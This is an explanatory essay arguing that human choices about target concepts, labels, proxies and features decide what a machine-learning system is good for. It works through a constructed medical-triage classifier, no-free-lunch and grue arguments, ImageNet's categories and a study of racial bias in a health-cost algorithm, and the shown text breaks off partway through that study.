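# How the design of data, more than the learning algorithm, decides what a machine-learning system is good for

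## What people decide and what the algorithm learns

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by fitting a program to examples instead of having people write out its rules by hand. In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct output: a photograph with the name of the animal it shows, or a scan with a diagnosis. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to produce a function, a rule that turns any new input into an output. Some people in the field think that the examples, and the decisions people make in preparing them, do more than the algorithm to determine what the finished system is good for, although algorithms get much of the public credit for progress.

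### A small classifier

Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. A medical practice has more callers each morning than its doctors can see, so it wants a program that sorts callers into "today" and "can wait". A program that sorts cases into categories is called a classifier. The target concept is what the practice wants to know about each caller, namely whether they need a doctor today.

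The practice has 10,000 records of old calls, each with the caller's age, temperature, days of illness and hour of calling, plus the decision of the nurse who answered. The first four are the features, the recorded properties that the program receives as input. The nurse's decision is the label, the output that counts as correct. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target concept, which nobody recorded for these callers. Nurses are good at these decisions, but they make mistakes, and they book fewer people when the diary is full.

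A learning algorithm consists of a model family, which is the set of functions on offer, and a procedure for picking one of them. A very simple family gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and answers "today" if the total passes a threshold. Four weights and a threshold make five adjustable numbers, or parameters, and each setting of the five is a different function. To compare settings, the procedure needs a loss, a number for how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. The procedure starts from some setting, computes the average loss on the examples, nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers it, and repeats until the nudges stop helping. (In practice it uses a smoother loss, because a count of errors usually doesn't move at all under a tiny nudge.)

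Neural networks have far more parameters, but the same logic applies. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as choosing, from a set of neural networks, the one that minimises average loss on a sample.

A low error on the records used for fitting proves little, since a flexible enough function could memorise them. So the practice sets aside 2,000 records as a test set and fits the function to the other 8,000, the training set. It then counts the function's mistakes on the test set. If the classifier's label differs from the nurse's on 180 of those 2,000 records, its test error is 9%.

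Before any of this ran, people had already decided:

- what the program should find out (who needs a doctor today, as opposed to who will turn up in the emergency department if nobody sees them);
- what to use as the label. They took the nurse's decision. They could have looked up who was in hospital a week later, or paid two doctors to reread the notes;
- which features to record. Nobody asked callers about shortness of breath, so no function can use it;
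- which calls to include. All 10,000 come from one winter at one practice, and someone deleted the records without a temperature;
- how much each mistake costs. With a loss of 1 for every error, a missed pneumonia counts the same as a wasted appointment;
- which test to run, and what score is good enough to put the program on the phones;
- which model family and fitting procedure to use.

Only the last item concerns the learning algorithm, and people choose that too. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that even the loss is the designer's choice. The algorithm only finds values for five numbers.

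### Three strengths of the claim

"Data matter more than algorithms" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

The weak form of the claim, that no algorithm can recover what the data leave out, is close to a theorem. Suppose 100 callers have identical records, down to the hour of the call, and the nurses marked 30 of them "today". Any function must give all 100 the same answer, because nothing in the input tells them apart. Answering "can wait" is wrong 30 times and answering "today" is wrong 70 times, so no function can make fewer than 30 errors on these callers. The smallest error that any function of the given features can reach, taken over all possible callers, is called the Bayes risk. A better algorithm cannot lower it, but adding a question about shortness of breath might.

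The weak form is true, but little about algorithms follows from it, because data can contain everything needed and still be of no use. *the data scaling hypothesis*, an online essay on the view that data are the main bottleneck, gives the example of 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles that ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Anyone can generate an unlimited number of these puzzles with their solutions, but nobody expects any architecture (the layout of a neural network) to learn from them how to solve every such puzzle.

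The middle form of the thesis is that most of the difference in usefulness between systems comes from design and data. This is an empirical claim that could hold for medical classifiers but fail for game-playing programs.

One argument for the importance of data is that machine-learning systems get their skill from the people whose behaviour they are trained on. *How to create an AI startup*, by the statistician Jeff Leek (2016), describes the best-known applications of the time as ordinary statistical models with many parameters, fitted to records of human behaviour. On Leek's account, an AI firm typically gets a large number of people to do something repetitive but possibly complicated, like labelling pictures, driving cars or answering requests. It records everything they do, fits a very large model to the records, and then uses the model in place of the people. Leek's example is GoButler,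 a service that trained a model on its employees' work and then replaced them with it. If the value arises this way, the people are the training set, and Leek wonders whether they might have a legal claim to some of it. Leek also credits fast computers and models large enough to capture subtle structure, so the argument does not rest on data alone.

In *Learning how to make a thing learnable is harder than learning it*, the programmer Paul Chiusano splits learning into making a problem learnable and then learning it. A human body has around 10^28 atoms, and almost no arrangement of that many atoms would be alive. Evolution succeeds because it searches over genes, a much smaller space in which far more of the possibilities produce something that lives. In machine learning, people usually do the equivalent work by finding a representation so constrained that a simple algorithm can handle it,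 and Chiusano thinks this is the hard part. The medical practice did this when it reduced a worried parent's rambling call to four numbers and a yes or no.

Chiusano's argument is good, but it is about how much credit belongs to people rather than fitting procedures, which is a different question from how much belongs to data rather than algorithms. Someone who designs an architecture that suits images has also made a problem learnable. So the argument supports the claim that design matters more than fitting, but it does not establish whether the design that matters is that of the data.

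Others argue from history. In the 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that cultivating good training sets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than algorithmic work alone, and that it might even be simpler to make AI friendly through its data. In the 2025 Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI*, Jack Morris credits each of the four big breakthroughs in language models to a new source of data. But new data tend to arrive together with new methods and faster hardware, so experiments that vary one thing at a time are better evidence than these histories. In a small-scale experiment of this kind, Patel and Han (*pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) found that data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 since 2019, compared with 3.7 for model recipes.

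### "Nothing else"

James Betker (2023) makes the strong form of this claim in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a short post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. A generative model produces text or images, and its examples need no separate labeller. For a language model, the correct output is the next word of something a person wrote. Betker noticed that training runs came out much alike, and that even image generators with quite different architectures ended up producing the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that architecture, settings and optimizer (the fitting procedure) are only ways of using computation to approximate the dataset. The claim applies to models with enough weights and enough training time.

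*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) supports this observation with three diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step from a random start. Two share one type of architecture and the third has another, but all three converge to the same distribution of images and produce identical pictures from the same random start.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for language models in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained a transformer (Llama) and a model with a very different internal mechanism (Mamba) on several text collections, added published models, and compared over 6,000 saved checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on downstream tests such as question answering. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, while changing the architecture, model size or optimizer settings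 hardly moved it. So two models trained on the same text to a similar loss should do about equally well on the tests.

Models trained on different text still differed on the tests when they had the same loss on a common reference text. Equal loss therefore does not guarantee equal test results, and the comparison is not quite circular. But it holds the training loss equal, so it leaves out how much computation each architecture needs to reach that loss.

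The word "nothing" makes the strong form of the claim false. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports an experiment with slight variations on one standard architecture, all trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and all started from the same noise. Some variants copied their training photographs, while others produced fairly realistic faces that matched no photograph in the set. Theory predicts something like this, because a diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly would only ever reproduce it. The ability to make a new face therefore has to come from how the model falls short of a perfect fit, which depends on the architecture. A thousand images is a tiny set, and the differences may fade as the data grow. Betker's observation about large models would then hold, but the general statement would still be false.

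Betker's other essays also give the algorithm a larger role. *Compute Multipliers*, published a few months later in 2023, is about changes that reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss at every model size. A 20% gain in efficiency is like having 20% more processors, and Betker wants researchers to judge every new architecture, optimizer or dataset with computation held fixed. In *Learned Structures* (2024), Betker accepts that a few kinds of architectural change improve performance across scales: those that keep training numerically stable and those that give a network new ways for its parts to interact. This fits with the earlier 2023 post if "enough training time" is always available, but in practice training time is limited. On a fixed budget, a more efficient algorithm gets closer to the best performance the data allow, and users will notice the difference.

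In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and a reward function scores the results. Betker (2025) explains in *The Paradigm* that a model trained this way learns a policy, a way of acting that earns reward, rather than the distribution of a dataset. Betker sees two remaining obstacles, letting models interact with the world in enough detail and finding robust ways to measure whether they have done the task. People still have to design these interactions and measurements, but a fixed dataset is no longer the only thing that shapes the model.

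### Where the error comes from

The middle form needs some way of dividing up a system's failures. Statisticians have a standard device for this. They line up several error rates, each belonging to a slightly more favourable situation than the one before, and take the differences. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, derive the classical two-part version in this way, with one part for the limits of the model family and one for the limited number of examples. To cover the decisions of the medical practice the line has to be longer:

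- A is the error of the fitted function on the target concept, among the callers it meets in use.
- B is the error of the same function on the label, among the same callers. (The label here is what a nurse would have decided.)
- C is its error on the label in the training population, meaning the whole pool of calls from which the practice drew its records.
- D is the lowest error on the label in the training population that any function in the model family can reach.
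- E is the lowest error there that any function of these features can reach, whatever the family. This is the Bayes risk again.

Then

```
A = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D) + (D − E) + E
```

B, C, D and E cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Suppose, still as a constructed case, that the practice's program goes into service across a whole region in summer. A panel of doctors reviews the calls and finds that the program was wrong for 25% of callers. It was wrong for 16% when measured against what nurses would have decided. On the winter calls the figure is 9%, compared with 7% for the best weighted sum of the four features and 6% for the best function of any kind.

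| Part | Where it comes from | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A − B, the proxy gap | nurses' decisions differ from real need | 25 − 16 = 9 |
| B − C, the shift gap | summer callers across the region differ from one practice's winter callers | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| C − D, the fitting gap | too few records, or an imperfect search for the best parameters | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| D − E, the family gap | a weighted sum is too simple | 7 − 6 = 1 |
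| E, the floor | the four features leave things out | 6 |

A perfect algorithm would find the best possible function of these features for this label in the training population. It would close the fitting gap and the family gap, which together are 3 points. If nothing else changed, the program would still be wrong about 22% of callers, so the error in use would fall by about an eighth. The developers would conclude that they had removed a third of the error, because their test set comes from the winter records, where it would drop from about 9% to about 6%.

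These invented numbers show only that the middle form could be true. It is just as easy to invent 1 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 3, where a perfect algorithm removes 20 of the 25 points. Real numbers are hard to get. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that even the plain error over a population is unknown in practice, and that people can only measure the average loss on a sample. To measure the proxy gap, they also need an independent assessment of the target concept, like the one from the panel of doctors, and if they had that for every caller, they would have used it as the label.

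It is also hard to divide the credit between the data and the algorithm. The fitting gap shrinks when the practice collects more records, so part of it is due to the data. The floor depends on the choice of features, so the practice could lower it by asking one more question. Dubois and colleagues treat the floor as zero in their main analysis, arguing that no design choice affects it, which is reasonable when everyone works from the same images and labels.

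The split also depends on the order of the steps, and Dubois and colleagues give the same warning about their own version. Suppose the program's error on real need among the winter callers was 20%. If we go from A to C through that number, the change of callers accounts for 5 of the 16 points and the label for 11, instead of the 7 and 9 in the table.

Dubois and colleagues measured a sum of this type for 169 image models that first learn from unlabeled pictures and then get a simple classifier on top. The counterpart of the family gap was negligible. The error due to the label-free training method used to be the largest part, and better methods reduced it steadily between 2016 and 2019. This was real algorithmic progress, but the yearly comparison could not have shown any other kind. It included only models trained on one image collection, ImageNet, and tested on other images from it, so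 there was no room for a proxy gap or a shift gap.

The most serious complication is that the proxy gap and the shift gap depend on the algorithm as well as the data. Both compare errors of one particular function, so they change when the algorithm picks a different function. The proxy gap can even be negative. If nurses make random mistakes on 8% of calls, and a function is right about real need 95% of the time, that function will disagree with the nurses on about 12% of calls but be wrong about real need on only 5%. However, the proxy gap can never exceed the share of callers in use for whom the nurse's decision and the real need differ, and the data fix that share.

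The choice of algorithm can also affect the shift gap. Suppose that this practice, unlike others in the region, took only emergency calls before eight in the morning. The hour of the call would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label very well in the winter records but hardly at all elsewhere in the region. One function might rely on the hour and another on temperature, and both could get 9% of the winter labels wrong. In use, the function that relies on the hour gets 16% wrong and the other perhaps 10%. Choosing the better one reduces the error by 6 percentage points, twice the reduction from the "perfect" algorithm, with no change to the data. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a neural network's architecture determines which functions are available, and the optimizer selects one of them. When many functions fit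 the data and pass the test equally well, a condition known as underspecification, the practice cannot tell from the winter records which one it has.

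## Choosing the concept to be predicted

The 25% at the start of the medical practice's table is the error in judging who needs a doctor today. The practice chose that question, and every line of the table depends on it. If it was the wrong question, the program could get every caller right and still be of little use, and nothing in the calculation would show the problem. So it matters whether the data could have determined the choice. There are several arguments from philosophy and computer science, all about thirty years old or more, that data alone could not. Their mathematics is sound, but it proves less about real data than people sometimes think.

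### Swans and ducklings

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that casts doubt on the idea that we can get categories out of data by grouping similar things and naming each group.

Suppose that the similarity of two objects is the number of classes they both belong to, and that any collection of objects counts as a class. With n objects there are 2^n classes, because each object can be in or out. Any two objects share 2^(n−2) of these classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. Every pair of objects is therefore equally similar.

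With two swans and a duckling, n is 3 and there are eight classes, including the empty one. Each pair shares 2^1 = 2 of them:

| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| swan 1 and swan 2 | {swan 1, swan 2} and {swan 1, swan 2, duckling} |
| swan 1 and duckling | {swan 1, duckling} and {swan 1, swan 2, duckling} |
| swan 2 and duckling | {swan 2, duckling} and {swan 1, swan 2, duckling} |

The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures the resemblance between two objects by dividing the number of classes that contain both by the number that contain at least one. If there are n objects in total, 2^(n−2) classes contain both, 2^(n−2) contain only the first, and 2^(n−2) contain only the second, so the result is one third for any two objects and any finite n. By this measure, two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling,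 which is why Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling.

Treating "swans" as a real category but not {swan 1, duckling} requires a judgement about which classes count, and a bare list of objects contains no such judgement.

Choosing which features to record helps decide which cases are similar only if those features count for more than the combinations that can be built from them. Suppose the practice records only whether a caller has a fever and whether they have a cough. There are then four kinds of caller, and 2^4 = 16 different yes-or-no properties that depend only on these two facts, such as "has a fever or a cough but not both". Any two different kinds of caller match on exactly 8 of the 16, so by that count someone with both symptoms is as similar to someone with neither as to someone with only a fever. Counting only the two recorded features gives a more sensible answer.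 Someone with both symptoms then matches someone with only a fever on one feature, and matches someone with neither symptom on none.

Blumson considers whether philosophers can avoid the conclusion by admitting fewer properties. Admitting only those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, doesn't help, because ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in those respects. David Armstrong's theory accepts some "and" properties but no "or" or "not" properties. On Blumson's analysis, it leaves each thing with only one property, so any two different things have nothing in common. Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and give them unequal weights. Philosophers disagree about whether such weights reflect human interests or something in nature. Blumson leaves that question open, and someone building a classifier can too, but the weights still have to come from somewhere.

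### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman found a related problem with predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with a gem expert whose notebook records many emeralds, all green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore grue as well as green, so the notebook fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after t will be blue if the first claim is true and green if the second is.

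The date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same word with the colours swapped) would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and no rule of grammar or logic gives a reason to prefer one.

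Suppose the practice's records end in March. A grue-like alternative to the rule "book callers with a fever" is "before 1 April, book callers with a fever, and from then on, book callers without one". The two rules make the same mistakes across all 10,000 records, including the 2,000 in the test set. Nobody would use the second rule to answer the phones, but the records give no reason to prefer the first.

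Goodman called his solution entrenchment. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, his rule is to choose the one with the better-established word. This describes how people choose without showing that they choose correctly, and Goodman thought it was a mistake to ask for a deeper justification. A lot of machine learning works in a similar way, since developers usually adopt categories that already have names.

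In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proves a general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and the ugly duckling. Michael Titelbaum argues in *Not Enough There There* that the difficulty affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because the evidence doesn't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. Titelbaum also thinks that distinguishing natural from unnatural properties doesn't solve it.

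### Labels for cases nobody has seen

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar argument about learning programs. A program could keep every rule consistent with its examples and take a vote among those rules on each new case. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which the vote is tied because every possible rule is a candidate. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds has ruled out all but four of these. For each untried kind, two of the four label it tasty and two label it not tasty. Trying a seventh kind leaves two rules, which disagree about the eighth.

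When several rules fit the examples equally well, a learner needs some other reason to exclude or prefer some of them. Mitchell called any such reason a bias, which here means neither prejudice nor dataset bias. The practice's weighted sum is a strong bias because it excludes almost every possible function of the four features.

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, from the 1990s, extend the argument to all learning algorithms at once. Suppose three callers are not in the practice's records, and all eight ways of labelling them are equally likely. T stands for "today" and W for "can wait". One program answers TTW and another says W to everyone:

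| True labels | Errors of TTW | Errors of WWW |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 1 | 3 |
| TTW | 0 | 2 |
| TWT | 2 | 2 |
| TWW | 1 | 1 |
| WTT | 2 | 2 |
| WTW | 1 | 1 |
| WWT | 3 | 1 |
| WWW | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Averaged over the eight possible labellings, both programs make 1.5 errors out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. Any other set of predictions would have the same average, because it would make no errors under one labelling, one error under three labellings, two errors under another three, and three errors under the last.

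Learning from earlier results makes no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using the results of the days before. Over three days there are 128 possible strategies, and they all have the same spread of errors across the eight possible histories. If we know a strategy and the days on which it was right, we can work out what happened on the first day, then what the strategy predicted for the second, and so on. Each history therefore produces a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, and since there are also eight patterns, each occurs exactly once.

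Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means trying each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, does just as well over all possible problems when wins and losses are weighted by their size.

### Do all labellings count equally?

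All these results treat every class or every labelling as equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this greatly weakens Wolpert's conclusion. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of each new case is a fair coin toss whatever came before, so the theorem shows that all algorithms are equal when learning is impossible.

Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about the world. He points out that showing the real distribution to be uneven doesn't show which algorithm suits it. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on. He adds that, averaged over all possible distributions of problems, the algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average needs a justification as much as the first one did, and that it is up to Wolpert to give one. A weaker statement holds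 without any assumption about which situations are likely. For every procedure that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a model family as input along with the data, and theory can show that they do about as well as that family allows. On this view someone has to supply a bias, but it need not be a different one for each problem.

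Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that a single bias, towards simplicity, is useful across a wide range of problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings are complex by this measure. Of all the ways to label 10,000 records with yes or no, fewer than one in a million have a program at least 21 bits shorter than the plain list of answers. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of several image collections and data tables, and most shrank far below the length of the plain list, which random labels would almost never do.

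They also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks apply the same local filters across a whole image, which makes no sense for a table, but they still predicted the labels well. In another experiment, untrained language models with random weights generated strings of ten binary digits. Simple, repetitive strings came up exponentially more often than complicated ones.

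Wolpert's answer to earlier arguments of this kind is that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world, so it is consistent with his theorems. That is correct, but Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that the assumption fits the data people actually use. It also deals with the grue-like booking rule, which needs an extra clause about 1 April. (In a programming language with "grue" as a basic word the extra clause would move to "green", so Goodman's puzzle doesn't go away completely.)

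Simplicity helps a learner extend labels to new cases, but someone must first decide what the labels are about. The same type of network learned to predict both clicks and delays, and nothing in it determined which was worth predicting. In the practice's records, "is over 65" and "called before nine" are much simpler concepts than "needs a doctor today", but much less useful. If anything, the success of general-purpose learners supports the middle form of the thesis, because when one algorithm can handle many problems, systems for different problems differ mostly in their examples and labels.

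### Features without human categories

Another reply is that networks now learn good features from data. Learned features have largely replaced the image features that engineers used to design by hand. The image models that Dubois and colleagues compared even learn from pictures without any labels, and language models learn from plain text. If useful features emerge without anyone naming a category, perhaps people don't need to choose concepts at all.

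Renato Negrinho, in *The illusion of unsupervised learning*, argues that human choices are present in unlabeled data from the start. An algorithm can group similar items only after an expert chooses a space in which to measure the distance between them. People also produce data for a purpose. They post holiday pictures on Instagram but rarely photograph a fork on its way from the plate to their mouth, although they see this every day. A robot learning about eating from Instagram would lack most of the data it needed. Similarly, a large collection of text covers what people thought worth writing down.

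Negrinho also counts every influence on a model as supervision, including its architecture and even the existence of the data. This use of the word is so broad that it makes "all learning is supervised" true by definition. The narrower point about what people photograph and write is more useful, because one can check it for a particular dataset. It shows only that human interests influenced the data from which the features were learned, not that the features are bad or that they match any existing list of categories.

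A developer also needs a way to tell whether the features are useful. Dubois and colleagues judged theirs by the errors made when using them to predict human labels. Features that separate pictures by brightness may work well for setting a camera's exposure but be useless for finding tumours. Learning without labels can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a developer needs, but the developer still has to say what the system is for.

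### The thousand classes of ImageNet

ImageNet, the image collection behind much of this research, took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The textbook chapter *Datasets* explains that WordNet groups nouns with the same meaning into sets called synsets, so that "car" and "automobile" share one, and arranges the synsets in a tree, with "chair" under "furniture". The first release of ImageNet used about 5,000 synsets as categories, with some 600 images each. By the autumn of 2011, it had about 32,000 categories.

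ImageNet's creators collected pictures for each category by searching the web and the photo-sharing site Flickr for the nouns that named it. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then decided whether each picture belonged to the category. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years. They could reject a picture but had no way to report that the category itself was poor.

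Most people who say "ImageNet" mean a selection of 1,000 categories that became the standard benchmark through a yearly contest. The selection is odd, with 118 breeds of dog but only three categories of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The reasons for the exact choice are not entirely clear, but researchers at the time wanted to get better at telling apart many classes, some of them very similar. Dog breeds were a hard test of this, whether or not a system that could identify them would be useful.

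Borrowing categories from a dictionary also caused trouble. The 1,000 categories include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In WordNet a sunglass is a lens for starting fires, but an image search for the word mostly finds things that people wear. The two categories therefore contain largely the same kind of picture, and no algorithm can reliably tell them apart. The full collection's many categories for people were a more serious problem. Some were insults, and others, such as "kleptomaniac", named things that a photograph cannot show. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these categories, and ImageNet's creators announced that they were removing the offensive ones. Such words belong in WordNet because people use them, but that doesn't justify having a program apply them to strangers' faces.

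A strange choice of concepts can still produce something valuable. Developers often train a network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then adapt it to quite different categories, because the features carry over. But they have to provide labels for those categories, since a network whose only classes of people are groom, baseball player and scuba diver cannot sort patients without such labels.

### From an aim to a target

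Companies usually start with an aim, such as more sales or fewer complaints, and someone has to turn it into a quantity that a program can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes this process, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project aimed to improve the "leads" that a company sold to car dealers, meaning the details of people who might want to buy a car on credit. A good lead could mean several things, and the team turned to predicting people's credit scores, partly because of the data it could get. Passi and Barocas found that business staff and data scientists settle on such targets through negotiation, and rarely discuss openly whether one version would be fairer than another.

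For the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 with a grand prize of $1 million, Netflix turned the problem of recommending films into one of predicting ratings. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and asked them to predict others it had held back. Such predictions help with recommendations if people want to watch the films they would rate highly. That may often be true, but someone can give five stars to a three-hour documentary and still want a comedy on a Friday night. Predicting the ratings more accurately would not show which of the two that person wants to watch.

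Even where a cut-off falls is part of the concept. *Datasets* discusses a popular collection from the 1994 US census, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Almost all the women and Black people in it earn less than that. A standard model is correct for about 85% of people overall, but for about 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. Much of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because "below" is nearly always the right answer for these groups. A lower cut-off would have made the prediction problem different, and probably more informative, even with the same records.

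Before accepting a concept, it helps to ask who will act on the prediction. If a receptionist at the practice sees the program's answer while talking to the caller, "can wait" is advice, and the receptionist can overrule it if the caller sounds frightened. If the phone system acts on the answer automatically, nobody checks it. The practice might then want a third category, "a nurse should call back", for callers with little information in the records.

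The next question is what that person or system will do with the prediction. A distinction is worth predicting if it changes the best action. If callers with chest infections and callers with ear infections get the same appointment, telling them apart doesn't help with booking, though it may matter to the doctor later. A car's braking system doesn't need to distinguish 118 dog breeds, but a vet may need to distinguish some of them, because certain breeds react badly to common drugs. The opposite mistake is to put cases that need different actions into one category, so that even perfect predictions lead to bad decisions.

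"How ill is the caller?" is therefore the wrong concept for the practice to predict, although it sounds close to the right one. A caller with crushing chest pain is very ill and needs an ambulance instead of an appointment. Another feels fine but will run out of insulin tonight and needs a prescription today. A program that ranked callers perfectly by how ill they are would offer the first an appointment and tell the second to wait.

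## Choosing a measurement and producing the labels

The practice would do better to ask whether a caller is likely to come to serious harm unless someone acts today. That question covers both the caller with chest pain and the one running out of insulin. But no record shows what would happen if nobody acted, so the practice still needs a proxy.

### From a concept to a label

Getting from the question to a column of labels takes five steps:

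1. Define the concept closely enough for two people to apply it in the same way. Someone has to decide whether a night of severe pain counts as serious harm.
2. Choose something observable as the proxy, which for the practice was the nurse's decision.
3. Write instructions for the people who produce the labels. "Mark urgent calls" leaves each of them to pick a threshold. "Mark 'today' if you would not let this caller wait until tomorrow, however full the diary is" is better.
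4. Collect the judgements, ideally from several people who cannot see each other's answers.
5. Decide what to do when the answers differ. The practice could take a majority vote, ask the labellers to discuss the call, or keep the split as it is.

Labelling instructions can change the concept being measured without anyone noticing. Labellers can report a fact, such as whether the caller has a fever, or make a judgement, such as whether that fever justifies an appointment. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns that developers tend to assume factual labels are suitable for training a system to make judgements. When deciding on bail, for example, courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, although the decision is about what ought to happen to the defendant.

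It is hard to tell from a spreadsheet of labels how people arrived at them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* therefore recommends that publishers of health data describe who chose the labels and how they were generated, and point out labels that rest on a proxy or on one person's discretion.

### Testing a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems. Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count. If a ruler's errors scatter evenly around the true height, averaging many readings removes them. But people overstate their height on dating websites, men by more than women, and averaging doesn't correct that.

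A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. A New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching seldom changes that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something else.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and the practice could check its nurses' decisions against each of them:

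| Aspect | Question | A check on the nurse's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Do callers with chest pain nearly always get "today"? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Did the nurses also consider how full the diary was? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Does it agree with doctors who reread the notes? |
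| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with things that should make no difference? | Do callers with a strong accent get "can wait" more often? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in producing it? | Do callers marked "can wait" go to hospital less often? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the concept? | Are there more urgent calls during a flu epidemic? |
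| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Do callers learn to exaggerate? |

The usual test on held-out records answers none of these questions, because it compares the program with the same label that it learned from. (The questions apply equally to benchmark scores and to the rewards in reinforcement learning.)

Agreement between two measures can also be misleading if they share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, counts a person as a reoffender if police arrest them again within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, its scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests. None of these tools accounts for false arrests or crimes that lead to no arrest.

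A poor proxy also undermines the common advice to give an algorithm every available feature. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the reasoning is that informative features improve the predictions and the algorithm discards the rest. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two districts commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm given the district will correctly predict twice as many arrests in the first. Anyone who reads its output as the risk of offending will be wrong about both districts, whereas an algorithm without that feature would predict the same rate for both. Adding the district therefore improves the prediction of arrests, the label, but worsens the prediction of offending, the target concept.

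### Medical cost as a measure of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so algorithms help to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

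The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an audit that only compared the predictions with the label would have found little wrong. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

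The gap appeared when the researchers compared the scores with measures of health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

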